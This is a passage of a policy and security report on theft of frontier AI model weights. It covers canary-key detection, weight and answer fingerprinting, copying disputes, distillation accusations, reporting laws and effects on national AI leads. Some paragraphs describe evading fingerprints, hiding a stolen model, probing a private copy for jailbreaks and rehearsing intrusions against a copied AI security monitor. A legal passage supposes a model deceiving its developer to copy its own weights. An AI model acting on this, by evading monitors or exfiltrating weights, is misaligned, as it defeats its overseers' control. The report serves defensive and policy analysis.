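The customers could not have found any of this from their own records, because they saw only a request go out and an answer come back. Some of the requests carried a setting called Zero Data Retention, which is supposed to keep the provider from storing them. Moore told Cybernews that such a setting "only binds the first hop" (*AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*).

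OpenRouter, which had passed requests to the affected providers, found no breach of its own systems. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the Zero Data Retention label from 125 of the services it lists, some of them only as a precaution. It is also adapting the canary method for continuous use. OpenRouter did not name the three providers, but ENTER.CO identified them as Together AI, Phala and Novita in *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts*. They may not be the three that Dragos found hacked, because Novita blamed a configuration error that sent some requests to MiniMax from 28 May to 11 November.

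Stealing prompts is much easier to hide than stealing weights. A few thousand pages of text add almost nothing to a provider's traffic, so these providers might still have noticed a terabyte leaving. Dragos also learned of a theft only when someone used what it had planted. It would have missed an attacker who copied the requests and only read them, so more than three providers may have been hacked.

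A frontier developer could use the same method to watch a cloud partner whose logs it can't see. Among the files it delivers with the weights, it could include a working key to an empty account, with a different key for each partner. If an intruder used the key, Amazon's records of that account would alert the developer directly, even if the partner hadn't noticed the intrusion. The attackers in the Dragos experiment tried some of their stolen keys within hours, and an intruder who found this one might do the same. But an intruder who came for the weights could copy them without trying the key.

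## Signs of theft in a rival's models

A thief who uses none of the planted keys may still release a product built on the stolen weights. If a rival publishes its weights, the developer can compare them with its own. If the rival only sells access, the developer can compare the two models' answers, but if the rival releases nothing, the developer has no model to test.

### Comparing weights

A thief would probably train a stolen model further before releasing it, so a simple comparison of its file with the original would find them different. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) describes a trace that further training rarely removes. Every language model contains a table with one row of numbers for each token. The order of the table's columns comes from the random numbers the model started with, and training does little to alter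 it because reordering the columns, with matching changes elsewhere in the model, leaves the model's answers the same.

The method finds the reordering that best fits one model's table to the other's and gives the fit a score T. A perfect match scores d, the number of columns. The chance that two unrelated models would reach a score of T is roughly

p = d! × exp(−T² ÷ 2)

The factor d! is the number of possible column orders. With 4,096 columns, unrelated models should almost never score above about 245. The probability that they would score 410, a tenth of a perfect match, is about e^−54,000. Zhang and Goldstein report very strong matches even after trillions of tokens of further training, and their method made no errors on a benchmark of known relationships. They concede that some deliberate transformations might go undetected.

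Models trained from different random starting weights don't match, even when their training data is similar. A test that looks for a match would therefore miss a rival that distilled the developer's model into one of its own, but would probably detect a rival that kept training the stolen weights.

Other methods are less reliable. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested six of them on 56 open models from seven families, using the same cut-off for all.

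| Method | What it compares | Related pairs linked | Unrelated pairs wrongly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights directly | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that reordering doesn't change | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | The models' internal states while reading the same text | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | How strongly words in a sentence influence one another | 100% | 71.4% |
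| TrFP | How much each layer changes the internal state | 100% | 0% |

TrFP is the team's own method, and a different cut-off might have improved the competing methods' results. REEF reached 89% accuracy in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. But no cut-off can fully separate related models from unrelated ones, because one model in the test resembled an unrelated model more than its own later version. Seven independently trained models had internal similarities of 0.61 to 0.80, while untrained copies of the same designs averaged 0.46. Training on similar material apparently makes models more alike.

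Further training weakened PCS and ICS, the two methods that compare weights. Their scores fell clearly for some of the six models that other groups had built from Meta's Llama 2, while TrFP scores stayed close to 1. When someone had also cut out parts of the model to shrink it, PCS showed almost no similarity. The largest models in the main test had about 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

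### Comparing answers

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that requires only the ability to query the models. The tester sends the suspect model and its possible source the same random, hard-to-continue prompts and counts how often both choose the same next token. The test links the two only if they agree significantly more often than the suspect agrees with any of several unrelated models. On more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights, 90% to 95% of the links were correct, and the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships.

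Those figures would be worse in a search for stolen models, because few of the models tested would be stolen. Suppose that one of 100 rival models is derived from the developer's, and that the test finds 85% of derived models and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Only about 46% of its alarms would be correct. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that heavy further training or deliberate disguise could hide the relationship, and that similar training data could make unrelated models look related. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) notes that unrelated models may answer natural questions identically because they share public knowledge.

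A developer can make a stolen copy easier to recognize by training a secret into its model before any theft. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) describes the basic form, a prompt paired with an unusual answer that only the owner knows. The owner sends the prompt to a suspect model and checks whether it gives the expected answer. If an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching each secret, it would have a one-in-a-billion chance of matching three independent ones.

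The thief can try to remove the fingerprint by further training, or filter out the strange prompts used to check for it. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, completely defeated ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful. Newer designs hide the fingerprint across many ordinary-looking answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) claims that its version survives further training, pruning and merging with other models.

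More durable marks can be harder to interpret. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) proposes a mark that remains detectable even after a rival has distilled the model through its interface. A developer that found this mark could conclude that the rival had used its model, but not that anyone had taken the weights. The answer to a secret prompt that no customer has ever sent would be better evidence of theft, because it would be unlikely to appear in a distiller's training data.

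### Two disputes over copied models

In 2024 a small team of students in the United States released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Users soon accused them of copying a MiniCPM model from researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. One test, which Zhang and Goldstein mention, was whether Llama3-V could convert rare ancient inscriptions into modern Chinese characters. It could, and it made mistakes similar to MiniCPM's, even though MiniCPM's developers had prepared such material themselves and had not published it. The accusers also reported that Llama3-V behaved like MiniCPM with a little random noise added to its weights.

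The students first replied that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Within days two of the three apologised, said that the third had written the code, and withdrew the model. The inscriptions were persuasive evidence because an independently trained model was very unlikely to have learned them from public sources.

In mid-2025 Huawei published Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. A group called HonestAGI then claimed on GitHub that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, a claim that is still in dispute. The group had measured how widely each layer's weights spread around their average, and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns.

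Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied having trained Pangu by further training another manufacturer's model, and said it had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Defenders of Pangu objected that the same measure gave correlations above 0.8 for models that nobody thought were related. An anonymous author who claimed to belong to the Pangu team then alleged copying inside Huawei, but nobody has publicly verified the account.

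HonestAGI's method later reached 99.6% accuracy in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, but that doesn't settle the dispute over one pair of models. If a test wrongly links 0.4% of unrelated pairs, outsiders who try it on 200 such pairs have a 55% chance of at least one false match. They would naturally publish any match and leave out the other results.

MiniCPM and Qwen2.5-14B were both openly available, so neither case involved stolen closed weights. The accusers could run their tests because all the models were public. A frontier developer could run the same tests privately on a rival's published weights.

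### Why fast progress is weak evidence

Without a test of the weights, observers often point to how quickly a rival has caught up. The likelihood ratio measures how much such a sign is worth:

likelihood ratio = chance of the sign if the rival stole the weights ÷ chance of the sign if it did not

odds of theft afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

The table below starts from a 10% probability of theft, or odds of 1 to 9. All the inputs are invented, though the 0.5% chance of a false match is consistent with Tang's result of no false matches among 672 unrelated pairs.

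| Sign in the rival's model | Chance if stolen | Chance if not stolen | Likelihood ratio | Probability of theft afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| Answers like the developer's | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Matching weights | 90% | 0.5% | 180 | 95% |

A rival's rapid progress barely changes the probability that it stole the weights, because a capable rival could progress as quickly without theft. It may have found better methods itself, read about them in published papers, hired experienced people or distilled other companies' models. Distillation can also make a rival's answers resemble the developer's, so multiplying the likelihood ratios for rapid progress and similar answers would exaggerate the evidence of theft.

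Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, shows how hard such signs are to interpret. It beat several leading American models on some tests and cost much less to use. According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, a screenshot circulated in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that it did so in a significant share of its answers. A thief could easily train the model to stop using that name, so its use fits careless distillation better than theft. Internet text that quotes Claude could also contribute.

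On 22 July the White House's technology policy director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, citing information held by the US government. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw a lack of evidence even for distillation. China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to "self-reliance", according to Gokce (2026), in *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’*. The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* noted that Moonshot had made no statement. The Insider reported that Moonshot had promised to publish Kimi K3's full weights on 27 July. Anthropic could use them to check for shared weights, though a negative result would have no bearing on the accusation of distillation.

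### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on distillation (NSA, 2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies alleged that these firms had extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 US models.

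The allegations concern customer traffic, and someone could steal weights without creating any. The agencies described fraudulent accounts, requests sent through intermediaries that strip out identifying data, and systems that switched to another route when one was blocked. Just Security reports that Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024.

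The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights the agencies' cautious wording that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies also advised developers to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. If a developer made distinctive alterations for particular accounts and a rival's model reproduced them, that would point to distillation rather than theft. However, honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers.

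*Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports that none of the six companies immediately responded to requests for comment. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and distillation a common practice, and accused the United States of double standards. Distillation is indeed common. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that companies routinely distil their own models, and that Google makes its Gemini Flash models this way. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

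According to reports, the advisory does not accuse anyone of stealing weights. This is only weak evidence that no theft happened, because agencies that knew of one might have kept it secret.

### Why a thief would hide the model

Publishing a stolen model would expose it to the tests above, risk sanctions, and prompt the developer to close the route the thief might use to steal its next model. A state could avoid all this by using the model only internally, for research or hacking. It could also restrict the model to a few tasks whose results would have other plausible explanations.

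A company that wanted a public product could generate answers with the stolen model on its own machines and train a new model on them, starting from random weights. The new model's weights would not match the developer's, and the developer's traffic records would contain none of the questions used to generate the answers. Public accusations of distillation would also offer another explanation for the resemblance between the models. The developer might become suspicious if a rival's model resembled its own far more than the rival's known traffic could explain. But nobody has established how much traffic a given resemblance requires, and intermediaries hide some of the traffic.

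The Allies faced a similar choice in the Second World War, when British codebreakers at Bletchley Park were reading German messages enciphered on Enigma machines. Commanders could use the information, known as Ultra, only in ways that wouldn't reveal its source. In the Mediterranean the Allies often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to be seen near a convoy before they attacked it, so that the crews would think the aircraft had found them.

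In June 1941 the Admiralty knew the positions of several German supply ships and chose to spare two of them, the *Gedania* and the *Gonzenheim*, to avoid suspicion. British warships came across both by chance, and Germany lost them anyway. The German navy investigated its losses more than once and concluded that the cipher was still secure, preferring explanations such as spies and radio direction finding. But it also strengthened its precautions, and in February 1942 it added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' Enigma machines, which shut the codebreakers out of that traffic for most of the year.

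The Allies could lose their source overnight if Germany changed its ciphers, but a weight thief keeps the stolen model even after the victim finds out. Secrecy therefore mainly protects the thief's access to later models, and a thief who expected no further access might care little about being discovered.

### What could expose a hidden model

Limiting a model's use also limits its value. A state that wanted the stolen model to help its whole economy would have to give thousands of people access, and some would notice answers they recognised, as users did when Mistral's model leaked. Engineers would have to install and maintain it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows the secret has a 1% chance per year of exposing it. The chance that it survives for t years among n people is

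0.99^(n × t)

If each person who knew a secret had a 1% chance of leaking it each year, twenty people would have a 55% chance of keeping it for three years, and 500 people would have practically no chance. The assumed 1% may be far too high for a disciplined organisation. Thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, yet Germany never learned during the war that its codes were being broken there, and the public heard little about it until the 1970s. The Soviet Union found out because John Cairncross, who worked there, passed decrypted messages to Soviet intelligence.

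A foreign intelligence service might also learn of a theft that the developer had not noticed. The US government claims to know a lot about what happens inside Chinese AI companies. According to The Insider, Kratsios described an internal Moonshot platform for distillation and said that the company had obtained restricted Nvidia servers and used restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. He published no evidence that outsiders could check. An agency that learned of a weight theft from an informant or an intercepted message would have to decide whether warning the developer was worth the risk to its source.

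## Legal duties to report stolen weights

A developer that discovers a theft of its model weights may have to report it, though an agency that learns of one may keep quiet to protect its source. The rules differ mainly on whether a developer must report the theft itself or only once someone has been hurt. Three US state laws cover anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models are that large, but projections put the number at about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

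| Rule | Who must report | Is theft enough without further harm? | Deadline and recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Probably not | "Without undue delay", to the EU's AI Office | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed it | Yes | Five days from awareness, to the AI Office | None of its own | Voluntary |
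| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | No | 15 days from discovery, to the Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | No | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief, to the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | No | 72 hours from reasonable belief, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
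| US securities rule | Companies listed in the US | Yes, if it matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does, in a public filing | Set case by case | In force since December 2023 |
| US critical-infrastructure rule | Larger companies in 16 sectors, as proposed | Probably | 72 hours from reasonable belief, to CISA | No fixed fine; CISA can issue subpoenas and go to court | No duty until a final rule takes effect |

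### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". One kind is unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury", according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the law. The injury condition most naturally reads as applying to all three. On that reading, a developer that found its weights on a foreign server would not have to report it to California if nobody had been hurt.

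Another kind of incident is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in property damage. Property may be intangible, but the damage has to come from something the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. A person copying the weights therefore doesn't qualify, even if the model is expensive. If a model deceived its developer in order to copy its own weights, that might count as an incident, because the law separately covers certain kinds of deception by a model and doesn't require injury in those cases.

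California also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't cover a theft that made an attack likely but had not yet hurt anyone. Even after an injury, the developer would have to learn of both the theft and the injury and connect them, while the stolen model ran on machines the developer couldn't monitor.

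New York originally had a broader rule, in the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Mondaq, a legal news site, listed unauthorised access to the weights among the events that version made reportable, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the event had to provide evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the harm didn't need to have occurred.

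Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and agreed on changes with the legislature, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed in March 2026 aligned the law with California's. The New York State Senate text now contains the same injury condition, as does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Before its law took effect, New York therefore dropped the trigger that would have covered many thefts.

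All three laws apply the reporting duty to every frontier developer but allow penalties only against those with annual revenue above $500 million. The laws could also lose force. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warns that New York's and California's laws could be prime targets of a federal effort to challenge state AI regulation.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act focuses more on preventing model theft than on reporting it. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory text, asks developers of models with "systemic risk" to guard against theft and, separately, to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft that nobody has yet exploited probably doesn't qualify, unless regulators treat the loss of the weights as damage to property.

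The European Commission's code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act, goes further. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* lists exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach and sets a five-day deadline for reporting it. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself, so opening the weights without authorisation would count even if the company couldn't show that the weights left its systems. But the definition refers to weights taken from "secure storage", so it is unclear whether it covers weights read from an inference server's memory.

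A signatory has to report when it suspects a breach "with reasonable likelihood". The first report can leave out the cause, but the company must then update it at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. Developers that haven't signed can show compliance with the Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so its duty depends on the Act's narrower definition.

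### US federal rules

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident on Form 8-K, the filing that F5 used, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A theft can meet this test even if it causes no harm. The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so the theft of weights from a cloud partner could require disclosure. But NXP told investors that it expected no material effect from the theft of its technical secrets, and a company as large as Google could reach the same conclusion about one model. OpenAI and Anthropic were still privately owned in early autumn 2026, so they did not have this duty.

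The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 would apply to private companies, but they have no duty to report under it until a final rule takes effect. Under the rules CISA proposed in 2024, a substantial loss of confidentiality would be enough to require a report. The theft of a frontier model would plausibly qualify, and information technology is one of the 16 sectors covered. Congress told CISA to finish the rule by October 2025, but the agency moved its target to May 2026.

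### Deadlines that start with knowledge

These deadlines depend on what the developer knows, not on when the theft happened. In California the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois it can also run from when someone at the company learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so the company can't postpone its report by withholding a formal conclusion.

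Suppose a thief copied the weights on the first day of an intrusion and the developer discovered the theft after 122 days, Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage. If the laws covered theft by itself, a 15-day deadline would require the developer to tell the government by day 137, and a 72-hour deadline by day 125. The shorter deadline would cut the total delay by only 9%. If the developer never discovered the theft, neither deadline would start.

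### A reason not to look

A duty to report a theft can make discovering one more expensive. A developer that notices something odd gains financially from investigating if

p × (B − D) > c

Here p is the chance that a theft happened, B is what the developer gains by finding out (for example, it could close the thieves' route before its next model is ready), D is the cost of having to report the theft, and c is the cost of the investigation. Suppose p is 20%, B is $50 million and c is $2 million.

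| Cost of reporting (D) | Expected gain before costs | Worth investigating? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $10 million | Yes |
| $20 million | $6 million | Yes |
| $45 million | $1 million | No |

A company that hasn't established the facts has little to report, so raising the fine for failing to report would do little to make it investigate.

The formula also shows that broader rules have a drawback, because they give developers more reason not to look for thefts. The state laws don't require developers to report harmless thefts, so those laws give developers almost no reason to avoid finding one. The EU code requires its signatories to report far more thefts.

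No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has avoided an investigation for this reason, though companies have hidden breaches they knew about. In 2022 a US jury convicted Uber's former security chief of concealing a 2016 breach from regulators, and OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in private until reporters revealed it. A developer may also want to protect its next model more than it wants to avoid a report, especially if the thief could return.

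The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but make an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that had discovered a theft could hardly claim good faith if it told the public that its weights were secure. A company that had never checked for theft would have a stronger claim to the exception, though a court could still ask whether its confidence was reasonable.

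### Rules that require monitoring or audits

The EU code partly addresses the problem by requiring companies to collect evidence before an incident, since relevant information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of one, according to the European Commission text. Signatories also have to check outside sources such as police and media reports, tell users and business partners how to report incidents, and keep what they collect for at least five years. The outside checks and reporting instructions would help a developer learn of a theft from someone else, as NXP did.

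The code also provides for independent security reviews, and signatories give the reports to the AI Office where confidentiality allows. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires background checks on people who could reach unreleased weights and regular inspections of sites for unauthorised people or devices. The outside attacker it defines is a team of about ten professionals with up to €1 million, which is close to RAND's OC3 category, so a company could meet the standard and still fail to detect a state intruder.

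Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and its pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The audit checks whether the company complies with its own published safety framework, which must describe how the company protects unreleased weights and identifies incidents. It doesn't require a search for stolen weights. If the company commits in its framework to monitoring outgoing traffic, an auditor could check whether the alarms work and whether anyone responds to them. If the framework contains few commitments, the auditor will have little to check. Even if the annual audit caught every theft, it would catch them six months after they happened on average, assuming they happened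 at random times of the year.

All three states allow penalties against large developers that violate their own frameworks, and failing to carry out a promised investigation could count as a violation. In the example with a $45 million reporting cost, a guaranteed fine of $1 million would only make the investigation break even.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to monitor for unauthorised access to weights and to make sure staff can tell a technical fault from a reportable incident. That advice goes further than the state laws, which require a developer to describe its security practices but do not prescribe any particular monitoring.

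### Confidential reports, public disclosure and delay

A confidential report lets a government warn other developers about the same intruder and prepare for misuse of the model without telling the thief what the victim knows. It also costs the company less than a public one. In the example above, lowering the cost of reporting from $45 million to $20 million makes an investigation worthwhile. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but a leak from the agency could still reveal which defences had failed.

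Public disclosure lets customers, investors and other governments respond, and pressures companies to fix problems they might otherwise leave alone. It would also begin to fill the gap in the public record that makes the rate of theft hard to estimate. But criminals can exploit a disclosure rule. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV reported one of its own victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for not disclosing an attack, although the new disclosure deadline had not yet taken effect.

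The states plan to publish anonymised summaries, with California's due from January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois' from 2029. These will cover only incidents that meet the legal definition, so California's first report could omit a weight theft that a developer found in 2026, even if the developer followed the law. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might also guess which company an anonymised case concerned.

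An early announcement can also harm the investigation. An intruder who still has access could delete logs, install another hidden program or quickly copy whatever is left. The SEC rule therefore allows a delay if the US Attorney General determines that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days and can be extended to a total of 60 days, or 120 in extraordinary circumstances. F5 used this provision to delay announcing its breach.

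Delaying disclosure does harm when others could use the information to protect themselves. F5's customers could update or isolate their equipment once they knew of the breach. Nobody can change stolen weights, but possible targets could prepare for attacks that use the model. The state laws have no comparable provision for postponing a report to the government, and they let a developer amend its first report. A government could therefore start warning likely targets while the company kept the theft from the public.

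## What changes when the victim does not know

A government can warn likely targets of a stolen model only after someone discovers the theft. Until then, everyone except the thief acts as if nothing had happened. The table compares an undiscovered theft with a discovered one and with no theft at all, assuming that the thief is a rival state or a company working with one.

| | No theft | The developer knows of the theft | The developer doesn't know of the theft |
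|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer believes | Nobody else has the model | A rival has a copy | Nobody else has the model |
| What the developer does | Keeps to its plans | Closes the way in, guards the next model and reviews its plans | Keeps to its plans |
| What its government believes | The rival is as far behind as its public models suggest | The rival is closer than that | The rival is as far behind as its public models suggest |
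| What its government does | Plans around the lead | Helps with security, warns likely targets and may retaliate | Plans around a lead that has partly gone |
| What the rival believes | It has only its own models | It has the model but may have lost the way in | It has the model and can probably come back |
| What the rival does | Builds its own models and may attempt a theft | Uses the copy and prepares for a response | Uses the copy quietly and tries for the next one |

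A developer that doesn't know its weights were stolen makes the same decisions it would have made without the theft. In practice, a government or developer that learns of a theft may keep quiet, so the thief can also be wrong about who knows.

### A lead that is smaller than it looks

Americans who discuss their country's AI lead over China usually measure it in months. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, put it at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Yusuf Mahmood gave about seven months in written testimony to a congressional committee. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also starts from seven months, an average that the research group Epoch calculated from model release dates. The article adds two months because US developers often keep their best models to themselves at first, for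 a total of nine.

Suppose nine months is right for the rival's own models, but the rival copied the developer's best model three months ago. The rival now has what the developer had three months ago, so the real gap is at most three months. It is smaller still if the rival has improved the copy:

gap = the smaller of G and (1 − r) × t

G is how far behind the rival's own models are, t is the number of months since the theft, and r is how fast the rival improves the stolen model, as a share of the developer's speed.

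| Months since the theft | Gap the developer believes in | Real gap if the rival only runs the copy | Real gap if it improves the copy at half the developer's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 months | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |
| 6 | 9 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 9 | 9 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 | 9 months | 9 months | 6 months |

The developer's estimate is most wrong immediately after the theft. If the rival only runs the copy, the error disappears after nine months, because by then the rival's own models are as good as the stolen one.

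Epoch's average can't reflect a copy that the thief keeps private. If the thief trained a public product on the stolen model's answers, the product would narrow the measured gap, but analysts could attribute the narrowing to something other than theft. ChinaTalk cites an IFP estimate that the leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP attributes the missing half of that lead, about 6.5 months, to distillation. ChinaTalk thinks that following close behind a leader has other advantages too, including stolen weights. Analysts can't tell from the size of the gap alone how much each of these contributed.

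### Decisions that rest on the lead

Anthropic's 2026 safety policy ties a pause in development to a significant lead over competitors. The company can apply that condition only to the lead it thinks it has, so after an undiscovered theft it might pause when the policy was meant to keep it going.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 for slowing down to gain "an extra year or two" to work on alignment, making AI systems behave as people intend, before models reach critical capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he added that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime, and called for tighter chip restrictions and better protection against model theft. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, says democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

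On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called this substantial, because US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* summarises him as also thinking that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

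The next table shows how much a missed theft would change such a calculation. It assumes a rival keeps advancing at the speed the developer would have had without the delay. A minus sign means the rival is ahead.

| Length of the delay | Lead left if the rival is 9 months behind | Lead left if it is really 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 7.6 months | 1.6 months |
| Six months | 3 months | −3 months |
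| One year | −3 months | −9 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay would still work after an undiscovered theft of this kind, but a six-month delay would not. A one-year delay would use up the whole nine-month lead even without a theft, so it could work only if China also slowed down, by agreement or for lack of chips. The assumed speed of the rival is pessimistic. At half that speed, the rival would be level after six months instead of three months ahead.

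A developer can also keep training at full speed but delay its releases. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the US lead, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from. But a rival that had copied an unreleased model could learn from it throughout the delay.

The same problem affects a rule Anthropic has set for itself. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Anthropic wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. A thief who copied the model on the first day could use it for such research up to 90 days before the company that built it could.

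A developer can allow for a theft it has not discovered, because it can estimate the probability. In the earlier example, an 18% chance of theft remained when no alarm had sounded. The average lead is then

0.82 × 9 + 0.18 × 3 = 7.9 months

That is only slightly below nine, so a developer that looked only at the average would change little. But it would have an 18% chance of losing its lead if it paused for six months and the rival kept up its speed. How much that risk matters depends on what the developer thinks would happen if the rival got ahead.

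thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will not slow the frontier down on its own. If several US developers slowed down together, the lead that mattered would be the country's, and it would depend on all of them. Amodei says that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a theft from any of them could remove much of that lead. Anthropic might monitor its own weights perfectly and still misjudge how long the group could safely wait, because another company had missed a theft.

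### A private copy and an open door

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* says China could use stolen models to write malware that evades detection, find unknown software flaws and speed up its own AI research. China could do all of this whether or not the victim knew about the theft. If the victim did not know, China would also have an opportunity to attack the systems in which the victim still uses the same model.

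When someone tries to get around a model's safety rules on the public service, the developer's logs record the attempt, and the developer can close the account. A thief with a private copy can make millions of attempts that the developer never sees. The thief can also read the model's internal calculations to find out which changes to a request bring the model closer to giving a forbidden answer. A request that works on the copy will probably work on the original, although the developer may have separate filters that the thief hasn't copied.

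If the developer knew of the theft, it could retrain the model, add filters or withdraw it from sensitive work. Those steps would matter most if the model helped with the company's security. Hugging Face and OpenAI both use AI to look for suspicious activity, and a thief with a copy of the monitoring model could rehearse a break-in until the copy stopped flagging it. The thief would still have to guess which instructions and data the real monitor receives.

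An undetected theft also leaves the entry point open. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months, and a thief who still has access needs one month to copy each one. The thief would have the developer's best model for three months out of every four and be one model behind for the other month. If the developer closed the entry point after the first theft, the stolen copy would be one model out of date within four months and two within eight. A developer that misses one theft can therefore lose several models, and Chimera's repeated visits to NXP show that some thieves come back.

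### How strategic writing treats detection

In the best-known story about stolen weights, the victim notices the theft. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional US company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, which it has not released. An AI agent that monitors traffic detects an unusual transfer early one morning, too late to save the weights. The company's leaders tell the White House, and the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable".

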